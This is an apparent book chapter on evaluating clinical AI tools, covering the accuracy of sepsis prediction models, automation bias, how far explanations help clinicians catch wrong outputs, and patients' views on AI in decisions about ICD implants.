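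Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* why Epic's model was less accurate than the company had reported. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already noticed. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, because the company had defined sepsis differently. A hospital can't make much use of an accuracy figure until it knows which definition the developer used.

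Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that, in a later study, the model's accuracy was 62% with data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% with data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, an author of the study, suspected that some of the model's data reflected clinicians' own suspicions. Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so anyone with the list could have guessed this before any testing. In this case, inspecting the inputs, the least demanding form of questioning, would have given an early warning with little effort.

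Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, each of which had first adjusted it to its own past patients. It beat the first version everywhere, but the results varied widely:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
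|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases too early for a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's alert score of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer. The highest AUC also didn't come with the most reliable alerts. Out of 1,000 patients at MetroHealth, about 18 develop sepsis and the model flags 11 of them. It also flags about 39 of the other 982 (4%), so roughly four in five flagged patients don't have sepsis. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review, recommends measuring both sensitivity (the share of cases caught) and the share of alerts that are correct, using the score that will trigger alerts in practice.

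The first version was a form of logistic regression, which people could have read if Epic had published it. The second consists of boosted trees, which are harder to read, but it performed better, although the improvement may come more from the corrected definitions and local adjustment than from the trees. As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, so finding out that a model performs badly doesn't by itself get it replaced.

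### Other checks a hospital can run

An overall figure can hide a group of patients for whom the model does badly. Wong and colleagues compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those they expected from how common sepsis was in each group, but these categories don't cover patients' other illnesses. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version of the model did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Subgroup checks also need plenty of patients. If a hospital reviews 100 knees and only ten belong to people under 50, one error among those ten is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from below 1% to about 44%.

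For a risk score, a hospital also needs to check calibration, meaning whether the predicted percentages match what happens. Of all patients given a 1% risk of sudden death within three years, about 1% should die suddenly in that time. A model can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if every figure is half what it should be. This matters to the 66-year-old man's cardiologist because her decision to recommend an ICD may depend on whether his risk is 1% or 2%. Among 300 patients given a 1% risk, the hospital would expect three sudden deaths if the figure is right and six if the true risk is 2%. But even if the true risk is 2%, there is about a 15% chance of seeing three or fewer deaths, so the hospital could wait three years and still be unsure whether the figure is right.

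In a silent trial, the system runs on current patients but nobody treating them sees its outputs. This tests it on the incomplete and late data of real care, which tidy old records may not contain. Wong and colleagues partly did this, because the first sepsis model kept running in the background after the second took over the alerts. They would have preferred to test both silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. The best time for a silent trial is therefore before anyone relies on the system. In Copenhagen, specialists were going to read every X-ray anyway, so a silent trial on the first 200 patients would have done little more than delay the department's use of the system.

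Hospitals need to keep monitoring a model after adopting it because changes in patients and hospital routines can make it less accurate over time, a problem researchers call drift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, after nurses reported too many of them. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three or four weeks earlier. The new disease may have caused false alerts, but many of these patients were very ill, and more than a quarter of those in hospital during the first wave died or needed a transfer to intensive care. Counting alerts can quickly reveal a change, but a hospital needs to compare the alerts with patients' outcomes to tell whether the change is drift.

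### What these checks miss

Some faults can survive all of these checks. One example is the asthma rule from the pneumonia project, which the researchers found because they could read it. Validation at another hospital that also sent asthmatic patients to intensive care would have confirmed the rule, and so would a calibration check on asthmatic patients alone. A silent trial would have missed the fault too, because doctors would have gone on treating these patients as before.

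A performance check can also miss rare faults. If a model goes wrong only with a combination of conditions that affects one patient in 1,000, a review of 200 cases has an 82% chance of including no such patient. A hospital can test for a rare fault, but only if somebody thinks of it first, as the pneumonia researchers thought of pregnant women.

Alerts can also affect the outcomes that researchers use to judge them. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so untreated sepsis didn't count. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, which might make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new model arrived, so this effect was probably small. They didn't measure whether the model reduced deaths, which good predictions don't guarantee.

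Testing an AI tool on its own can measure its error rate, but not how it changes the people who use it. AuntMinnie's *AI improves evaluations of knee osteoarthritis on x-rays* reports a trial in which three of six junior radiologists graded knees better with help from an AI tool. At a second Danish hospital, Galsgaard and Buch followed radiologists who screen for breast cancer. One had started zooming in on the tool's markings to look for errors there, instead of reading the whole image independently.

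A radiographer who knows that the tool is wrong 13% of the time still can't tell whether it is wrong about the knee on the screen. After the first patient, a radiographer at the knee clinic began rechecking each X-ray against the tool's written justification. If the two clearly conflicted, the radiographer asked a senior colleague. These checks weren't part of the job and made each examination take longer, and the radiographer had no training in diagnosis.

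## Using explanations to catch a wrong output

A radiographer who rechecks a tool's outputs will catch some errors but also reject some correct outputs. Whether patients benefit depends on the balance between the two, so an explanation is a useful safeguard only if it improves that balance.

### When overriding helps

Suppose the Copenhagen knee tool only answers yes or no, and a wrong yes does as much harm as a wrong no. The tool errs at rate e. A reviewer overrides a share w of its wrong outputs and a share r of its right ones. Overriding a wrong output corrects it and overriding a right one creates an error, so the error rate after review is

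e(1 − w) + (1 − e)r

This is lower than e only if

w / r > (1 − e) / e

At the tool's 13% error rate in validation, the right-hand side is 0.87 / 0.13, or about 6.7. To improve on the tool, the reviewer must be more than 6.7 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. At 6.8%, the error rate the staff said they would accept, the threshold rises to 13.7. A more accurate tool is harder to improve on because the reviewer has more right outputs to override by mistake.

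In 1,000 knees, the tool gets 130 wrong. A reviewer who overrides half of these and 5% of the 870 correct outputs removes 65 errors and adds about 44, which leaves 109. If she overrides 10% of the correct outputs instead, she adds 87 errors and leaves 152, which is more than if she had not reviewed them at all. She catches 65 mistakes in both cases, so that count alone doesn't show whether her review helped.

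A reviewer who ignores the tool and reads the X-ray herself passes this test only if she makes fewer errors than the tool. To do better than she would alone, she needs a way to tell when to trust the tool over her own reading, which an explanation is supposed to provide.

Unequal costs change the required ratio. If overriding a right output does harm H, and overriding a wrong one prevents harm B, the condition becomes

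w / r > (1 − e) / e × H / B

Suppose the knee clinic considers a false diagnosis five times as bad as a missed case, which leads only to an MRI scan, and 13% of the tool's outputs of each kind are wrong. The required ratio falls to 1.3 for the output "osteoarthritis", so the reviewer can override it on fairly slight evidence. For "no osteoarthritis", the ratio rises to about 33, and she should almost always accept the output. If the ratio for either kind of output were below 1, overriding every output of that kind would do less harm than accepting them all, and the hospital should change the tool's cut-off.

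How bad each error would be matters even more for the man with the 1% risk. If advice against an ICD is wrong for one such patient in 100, the required ratio is 99 when the two errors are equally bad. It falls to about 2 if his cardiologist considers a preventable sudden death 50 times as bad as an unnecessary device. This calculation overstates the ICD's benefit by assuming it would certainly save him, but it shows why a doctor might reasonably override a system that is nearly always right.

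### Automation bias

Automation bias makes reviewers less likely to override wrong outputs. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a software security paper that draws on the same research, distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Radiologists using older mammogram detection software made errors of omission when they overlooked abnormalities that the software hadn't flagged.

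The review's clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but still graded only 45.5% correctly, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

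The effect can be much smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in tissue images was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. They switched to the AI's answer in only 67 of 560 assessments. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make switches from right to wrong more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

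Experiments may also exaggerate what happens in a clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with notes by those who didn't. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot. But this comparison provides little evidence of how they would have responded to a wrong assessment.

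### A model built to be wrong

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians spot a bad model. In 2022 and early 2023, they gave nine written cases to 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. All the patients had acute respiratory failure, a sudden loss of adequate lung function. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was the cause. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%.

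Six of the cases came with a model's output. For three, the model was reasonably accurate, and for the other three the researchers used models they had deliberately trained to be biased. One of these gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw a heat map with each output.

| Change in accuracy from 73.0% | Output only | Output and heat map |
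|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped somewhat. But even at the top of that range, they would have restored less than two thirds of the accuracy lost to the bias.

The heat maps contained a clue to the error. They highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Bones thin with age, so a network can estimate a patient's age from them. To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that the map highlighted bone, work out that the model was using it to judge age, and conclude that the output was not evidence of pneumonia. Jabbour explains the failure by saying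 that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

Someone who expects a heat map to point to disease could easily dismiss colour on the ribs as imprecision, often correctly. The outputs would also have looked sensible, since pneumonia is common at age 80. A more faithful explanation method wouldn't have solved either problem, because these maps already showed what the models were using.

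### Heat maps in a hospital and a factory

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found a clearer benefit in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They asked 113 American radiologists whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. About half saw only an AI tool's score, and the rest saw the same score with a heat map. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lesions found and the share of clear X-rays correctly passed, was 83.8% with the heat maps and 79.1% without. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole difference came from fewer false alarms.

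The researchers ran a parallel experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, who inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects. The published accuracies imply that the tool was wrong about five of the 50 X-rays and five of the 200 boards, which allows the override test to be applied to both groups:

| | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map |
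|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 57.7% | 50.8% | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Right outputs overridden | 27.6% | 17.9% | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Ratio | 2.1 | 2.8 | 13 | 69 |
| Ratio needed, equal costs | 9 | 9 | 39 | 39 |

The factory workers' review was harmful without heat maps but useful with them, because workers who had the maps caught more of the tool's errors and overturned fewer of its right answers. The radiologists with heat maps, however, followed the tool more often whether it was right or wrong. There were only five wrong outputs, so the fall from 57.7% to 50.8% could easily be due to chance, but nothing in these results suggests that the maps helped radiologists catch errors.

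Both groups of radiologists fell well short of a ratio of 9, so if all errors counted equally, the hospital would do better using the tool alone. But a missed lesion may be an untreated cancer, while a false alarm usually leads to another scan. In 1,000 similar X-rays, 140 of them with lesions, the tool alone would miss 40 lesions and raise 60 false alarms. Radiologists with heat maps would miss 13 and raise 196, and radiologists without them would miss 13 and raise 277. With heat maps, having a radiologist review the output is therefore worthwhile if a missed lesion is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. Without them, a missed lesion would have to be more than about eight times as bad. Many hospitals would accept either trade-off, but heat maps considerably reduce the number of extra false alarms for each additional lesion found.

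Senoner and colleagues suggest that an experiment that mixes biased explanations with sound ones, as the Michigan trial did, may make people trust all of them less and so understate the benefit of explanations. That could explain why heat maps added only 1.5 points when the Michigan model was accurate, but not why so few clinicians noticed the biased models.

In a pilot study of mammography, explanations didn't significantly help radiologists catch wrong AI suggestions. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, had 92 radiologists grade both breasts in 15 examinations, and deliberately made eight of the 30 suggestions wrong. The radiologists chose the right grade 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. One group saw only the suggestion, another could open a heat map, and a third could also open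 a chart of the features behind the suggestion. Errors didn't differ significantly between these groups. In a second experiment, some radiologists first watched a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, but this made no significant difference.

The radiologists opened the heat maps in 83% of cases, usually before looking at the suggestion, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%. A senior radiologist had drawn the maps by hand to mark the most suspicious areas, so the maps couldn't show whether a model was relying on the wrong thing. Most participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week. The pilot is decent evidence that a map of suspicious areas doesn't stop radiologists from following a wrong grade, but weak evidence about explanations in general.

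### Doctors and lay people

In a study of skin disease, primary care physicians seemed to withstand wrong AI outputs that misled lay people. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians an AI's prediction and confidence, either alone or with a heat map, similar images or a language model's written explanation. The lay people had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. The written explanation was the easiest to read, and it swayed them most whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was right, the written explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone. When the AI was wrong, the written explanation lowered their accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6 for the prediction alone.

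The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. The AI's wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy, whichever display they saw. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe describes this as clinicians recognising the AI's mistakes, and adds that they did best with no explanation.

Both claims are stronger than the data. Without help, the physicians ranked the right disease first only 11.5% of the time, so there were very few right answers that a wrong prediction could change to a wrong one. Their accuracy rose by about 26 points with the prediction alone and 18 with the written explanation, but the difference between those gains could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.27). *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's own department, Columbia DBMI, is more careful. It describes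 an effect that shrinks sharply with clinical training but doesn't disappear.

Better evidence that expertise matters comes from 320 medical students, who did the same task as the physicians and relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu's explanation, quoted by Zewe, is that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion. This fits the cachexia interviews, in which only the nuclear medicine specialists thought they could judge the SHAP display.

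### Written reasons and planted errors

The way a language model explains its diagnosis can affect how accurately doctors diagnose. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with working alone and by 7.2 points compared with a diagnosis that had little or no explanation.

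The researchers conclude that reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only when reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw only the diagnosis. When they saw the list, they followed the model's wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time, perhaps because five options look complete and discourage doctors from considering others.

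Radiologists also followed right diagnoses about as often when the reasoning was faulty (94%) as when it was sound (91%). If they had been judging the model by its reasoning, some of them should have rejected diagnoses that came with faulty reasoning. Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from the model's higher accuracy, which was 80% when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When all three versions were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect.

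The radiologists who saw the reasoning overrode about 70% of wrong diagnoses and less than 10% of right ones, a ratio of at least 7. In a yes-or-no task where the model is wrong 20% of the time, a ratio above 4 would be enough to improve on the model's accuracy. Yet the model alone was more accurate than any of the groups. When there are many possible diagnoses, overriding a wrong one only helps if the doctor then finds the right one. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes three other randomised trials in which physicians who used a language model did not clearly outperform the model on its own.

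In a study of rare blood diseases, physicians gave an answer, then answered again after seeing a model's diagnosis and once more after seeing its chain of thought. When the model's diagnosis was biased, they usually failed to improve or got worse. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that the chain of thought didn't reduce the harm. The estimates are very imprecise.

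Physicians can miss errors planted in AI advice even after training in how to use AI. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, designed a trial in which physicians could consult ChatGPT's advice on six invented cases, and the researchers inserted serious mistakes into one group's advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and that about 70% consulted the advice. Those who got the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

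Cited sources should be easier to check than reasoning. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then looked at a language model's answer with its sources and decided whether the sources supported it. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

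| | No source seemed to support the model | At least one source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the model's answer | 17 of 50 | 93 of 121 |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 | 8 of 23 |

The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the sources, because the model was right 92.9% of the time when most raters thought a source supported its answer and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, the physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The physicians also rated the sources, so some may have decided that a source supported the answer because the answer had already persuaded them. Even so, this is the best sign in any of these trials that clinicians can use supporting material to tell good advice from bad, as long as the material for good advice differs from the material for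 bad advice.

### Why the results differ

Much of the variation depends on how easily a person can use the explanation to check the output. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an output is easier than doing the task alone, but can increase it otherwise. If a heat map colours a corner of a circuit board, a worker can see that a component is missing there, but a radiologist looking at a coloured part of a lung still has to decide whether the shadow is a lesion or a blood vessel. In respiratory failure, the coloured X-ray isn't enough to check the output, because the diagnosis also depends on the patient's history and blood tests.

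Whether an explanation helps also depends on the type of error. The factory tool's mistakes concerned something visible, while Jabbour's biased models gave answers that were plausible for the patient's age. Explanations are least likely to help when a wrong answer seems plausible, because the clinician has no reason to examine them critically. Nobody can check the man's 1% figure on the day, so an explanation could at most help his cardiologist find a faulty input, such as an outdated scan.

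Most outputs are right, so an explanation that makes people follow the tool more will usually raise their average accuracy, even if it doesn't help them catch wrong outputs. A hospital that wants explanations as a safeguard should ask the supplier how often clinicians overrode wrong outputs with and without explanations. Senoner and colleagues and Spitzer and colleagues both reported these figures, and neither study clearly showed that the explanation helped radiologists reject more wrong outputs.

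### Judging before seeing the output

A clinician who records her own judgement first has something to compare the output with. In the skin study, physicians who saw the AI's prediction and a written explanation before answering were 19 percentage points more likely to follow the AI throughout than those who had answered first. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite earlier mammography studies in which poor software did more damage when radiologists saw its marks from the start than when they read the image alone first.

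People who answer before seeing the AI's output may cling to their own mistakes. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic software's suggestions helped physicians much more before they had formed a view than afterwards. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, compared a customised language model as a first and as a second opinion. Physicians scored 9.9 points higher than with conventional resources when they saw the AI's opinion first and 6.8 points higher when they gave their own first, but the difference between the two orders was not significant. In the skin study, too, final accuracy was about the same in either order. Judging first therefore seems to affect which errors clinicians make more than how many they make. It is most attractive where following a wrong output would do far more harm than ignoring a right one.

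An explanation also can't help when the clinician and the system make the same mistake. Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, calls this false confirmation. He asked 11 physicians to diagnose ear infections in children, first alone, then with an AI's advice, and finally with an explanation as well. More than two thirds of errors occurred when the physician and the AI were both wrong and agreed. The physicians trusted the explained advice more, and when it confirmed their view they tended to stop looking. The sample is tiny, but the finding supports Rosenbacke's objection to the proposal that doctors need to do nothing further when the AI agrees with them.

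### Showing uncertainty

A system can warn doctors which outputs are doubtful instead of asking them to judge its reasoning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning.

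This result is more encouraging than those of most trials of explanations, probably because a red light is harder to misread than a heat map. But half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than a doctor would normally see, so the lights had unusually many chances to help. Language models also miss some of the same errors, so all three raters may approve a wrong recommendation. The doctor would then see a green light, which could make her less careful than no light would.

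### Adding a second reader

A second person can catch errors that neither the clinician nor the tool would catch alone. Suppose a radiographer reads each of 1,000 knees before seeing the tool's answer and errs 12% of the time, within the range for human readers. The tool errs 13% of the time, independently of the radiographer. They disagree about 219 knees, which go to a second reader who also errs 12% of the time and gets about 26 of them wrong. The radiographer and the tool agree on a wrong answer for another 16 knees, which nobody checks, so about 42 errors remain, compared with 130 for the tool alone.

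If the radiographer sees the tool's answer first and drops half of her objections, right and wrong alike, only 109 knees reach the second reader. Total errors then roughly double, to about 86. A second reader is therefore much more useful if the radiographer has judged independently of the tool.

The true figures would be worse, because knees that are hard for the tool are often hard for people too. The arrangement also needs one person to read every knee and a second to read about a fifth of them. If a hospital most wants to avoid false diagnoses, it could reduce the work by sending only positive outputs for review.

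The man's cardiologist could ask a colleague who hasn't seen the 1% to read his letters and recommend for or against an ICD. If the colleague also recommends the device, their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both doctors are probably applying the same guideline threshold. It would add more support if the colleague gave different reasons, such as the brother's death or a change between the two scans.

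## Telling the patient: what people at risk of sudden cardiac death expect

The cardiologist can ask a colleague about the 1% figure, but she also has to work out what to tell the man, who has to live with the decision. Researchers studied doctors' attitudes to medical AI before they turned to patients'. Members of the PROFID project, which had tried to build a prediction model for this same decision, are among the few who have asked people at risk of sudden cardiac death for their views.

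### Four scenarios

For PROFID, researchers interviewed 24 patients, 15 from the Netherlands and nine from Germany, for about an hour each. Eleven had an ICD, and the other 13 had a heart condition that raised their risk of sudden death. The patients described their experience of illness, then considered four scenarios in which AI played a growing role in deciding whether a patient should get an ICD. For each scenario, they sorted labels by importance. Seven of the labels, including "transparency" and "human agency and oversight", came from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. The researchers added trust and shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient reach the decision together.

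Most patients accepted AI that only improved the doctor's estimate of risk. They saw this as a change in the doctor's work, much of which they already didn't understand. They worried more when AI took an active part in the decision, and all of them rejected the last scenario, in which the patient was left alone with the AI. They wanted a human to make the final decision, whatever the system recommended.

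Several also thought AI could make up for a cardiologist's tiredness at the end of a long clinic, or for a doctor's prejudice against a patient's looks or manner. One woman had had dangerous heart rhythms and an LVEF that she remembered as 42%, above the guideline threshold. The drug that lowered her risk left her too exhausted for family life, so she got an ICD instead. She found the choice hard and thought confirmation from a computer would have removed her doubts.

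A figure from PROFID's own AI model might have reassured her while telling her almost nothing about her risk. The researchers mention in a note that the model was not good enough to serve as the basis for the trials the project had planned. Patients who think of AI as objective, as many of these patients did, need to hear how well a particular model predicts before they take comfort from it.

### Who should question the system

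The patients agreed that clinicians should assess an AI system's reliability and that the system should be mostly explainable to clinicians, but they thought it was too much to expect the same of patients. One pointed out that patients can already look up their blood results and compare them with the normal range, but can't necessarily say what a low value means. This patient thought patients would have to study a whole new field to understand an AI system. The patients also wanted a doctor, rather than a specialised nurse, to discuss the result with them.

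Several patients would want to question the system about its reasoning themselves if no doctor were involved. Above all, patients wanted to see its track record and know how many people it had been used on before them. The researchers report this wish right after the scenario without a doctor, so it may be weaker when a doctor vouches for the system.

These answers support the view that the cardiologist must judge whether she can rely on the 1%, but they don't show that she must be able to dispute the model's reasoning. She could judge its reliability from validation results without seeing its reasons. "Mostly explainable" could also mean anything from a list of inputs to a full account of the calculation. The interviewers didn't ask patients to give up accuracy in return for an explanation. They also introduced the word "transparency" to every patient, so nobody knows how many would have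 raised it themselves. Patients' views on who should question a system can't show whether questioning catches errors. Testing that requires trials in which the system gives some wrong outputs.

Other interviews suggest that patients care more about whether a model works than about how it calculates. Researchers in the United States spoke to 40 patients and physicians about an algorithm that predicts survival with a mechanical pump for a failing heart. Both groups based their trust mainly on the accuracy of the estimates and on the data behind them. Clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, a study of software that reads heart tracings, were unsure whether patients wanted explainable AI. They agreed that patients want accurate systems that clinicians can trust and a clinician who is responsible for the outcome.

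In *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (Karger, 2026), which describes seven focus groups with 34 patients in Germany, many participants wanted the radiologist to make an independent diagnosis. They feared that a busy doctor would glance at the AI's answer and approve it. Trials of automation bias suggest that this fear is reasonable. A radiologist can meet the demand by reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer. The cardiologist can also form her own view before she looks at the 1% forecast, but she can't check the forecast, and the man should know that.

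All of this evidence comes from small groups. PROFID recruited its 24 patients, all volunteers, through patient associations and heart foundations, mostly online. They had similar ethnic, cultural and social backgrounds, and people who rarely use computers were probably missing. The volunteers may have been unusually interested in AI, and many had trouble telling some of the scenarios apart. Only a minority of those with an ICD had received it for the man's reason, a heart attack followed by a low LVEF. Interviews like these can show patients' reasons, but not how common each view is.

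### A right to a human doctor

PROFID's interviewers conclude that patients should have a right to a human doctor, not just to a human decision-maker. They argue that choosing an ICD involves weighing medical evidence against what a particular patient values. Software could account for his preferences only by assigning them a weight, and someone would have to decide in advance when the medical benefit outweighs them. A doctor can listen to his reasons and reconsider how much his preferences should count. Patients are also selective about what they tell people whose intentions they don't trust, so a doctor's empathy can affect what she learns from them.

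One man in the study had changed cardiologists after his first one told him that, with an ICD, he no longer needed to worry. He didn't doubt her medical judgement, but he was still worried and felt she had ignored it. His story supports the proposed right to a human doctor but also shows its weakness, because the doctor who let him down was human. Many of the patients complained that doctors were short of time and stuck too closely to guidelines. One half-joked that if things got any worse, he would rather talk to a computer for an hour. The right would do little for patients if the doctor had five minutes and read out the figure on the screen. The interviewers accept that further work is needed to settle what the right would include and whether the law could support it.

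PROFID's later survey of 470 patients gives the proposal some broader support. Lindinger and colleagues, who ran the survey and credit the idea to Maris and colleagues, found little enthusiasm for letting algorithms decide. The respondents had heart failure, a past heart attack or cardiac arrest, or an ICD. Of the 470, 354 finished the online questionnaire, which ran in 2025 and used short videos to explain the main ideas. The table gives average scores from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) in the three main countries.

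| Attitude | Germany | Netherlands | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is useful and should support medical decisions | 4.08 | 3.79 | 3.76 |
| I want to know whether and how algorithms are used | 4.50 | 4.21 | 4.50 |
| I want to take part in the decision about an ICD | 4.58 | 4.32 | 4.50 |
| Algorithms should make or determine the decision | 2.63 | 2.84 | 2.56 |

These volunteers also came largely through patient groups and were better educated than the general population, so the exact scores may not hold for other patients. But the gap between wanting AI's help and being willing to let it decide is so large that a more typical sample would probably show it too.

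### "Risk prediction models" and "AI"

Support for delegating the ICD decision depended heavily on what the technology was called, averaging 3.13 for "risk prediction models" and 2.18 for "AI", though one product can be both, as the cardiologist's is. Lindinger and colleagues suggest that patients associate personal risk prediction with individual care, and AI with secrecy and a loss of human control.

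The score of 3.13 does not mean that patients would let a risk model decide. For each technology, the questionnaire included a statement that it "should make the decision" and a milder one that doctors should base their decision on it. The published scores appear to average the two, so someone who strongly rejected the first statement and agreed with the second would score 2.5. The second statement describes what the ICD guideline already asks doctors to do with LVEF. The questions about risk models also came before those about AI, which may have affected the answers.

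Even so, a difference of nearly one point on a five-point scale raises a concern about disclosure. A hospital could get patients to accept its system more readily by calling it "personalised risk prediction" and leaving out the word "AI", without telling them anything more about how well it works. The cardiologist should therefore use both terms.

### What "how exactly" means

The high scores for transparency seem to conflict with the interviews, in which patients said they didn't need to understand the system. In two of the four statements behind these scores, the patient wants to be informed "how exactly" AI or a risk model is used in treatment decisions. In the other two, the patient only wants to know if one is involved.

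The four statements are about how the doctor uses the system, not how it calculates. A patient could strongly agree with all of them and still have no interest in Shapley values. He might want to know whether the 1% determined the decision, whether it was one consideration among several, or whether the doctor looked at it only after making up her mind. The doctor can answer these questions even if the system is a black box. Read this way, the survey is consistent with the interviews, in which some patients regarded the mere presence of a human beside the AI as a form of transparency.

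Some respondents probably did want the calculation explained, but the survey's wording doesn't let us distinguish them from the rest. Respondents could also agree without giving anything up, since nobody asked whether they would accept a less accurate system or a longer appointment in return. Patients who wanted more transparency also tended to see more benefit in AI, so their wish for information wasn't a sign of hostility to it.

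### Choosing between accuracy and explanation

People answer differently when getting an explanation means giving up some accuracy. In February 2019, 36 members of the British public sat on two citizens' juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. For five days they heard expert witnesses, discussed the issues and voted. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports how they chose between three systems in four situations. The first system was less accurate than a human expert but gave a full explanation, the second was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation, and the third was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

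| Votes for each system | Diagnosing a stroke | Matching a donor kidney | Shortlisting job applicants | Deciding how to deal with an offender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as an expert, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

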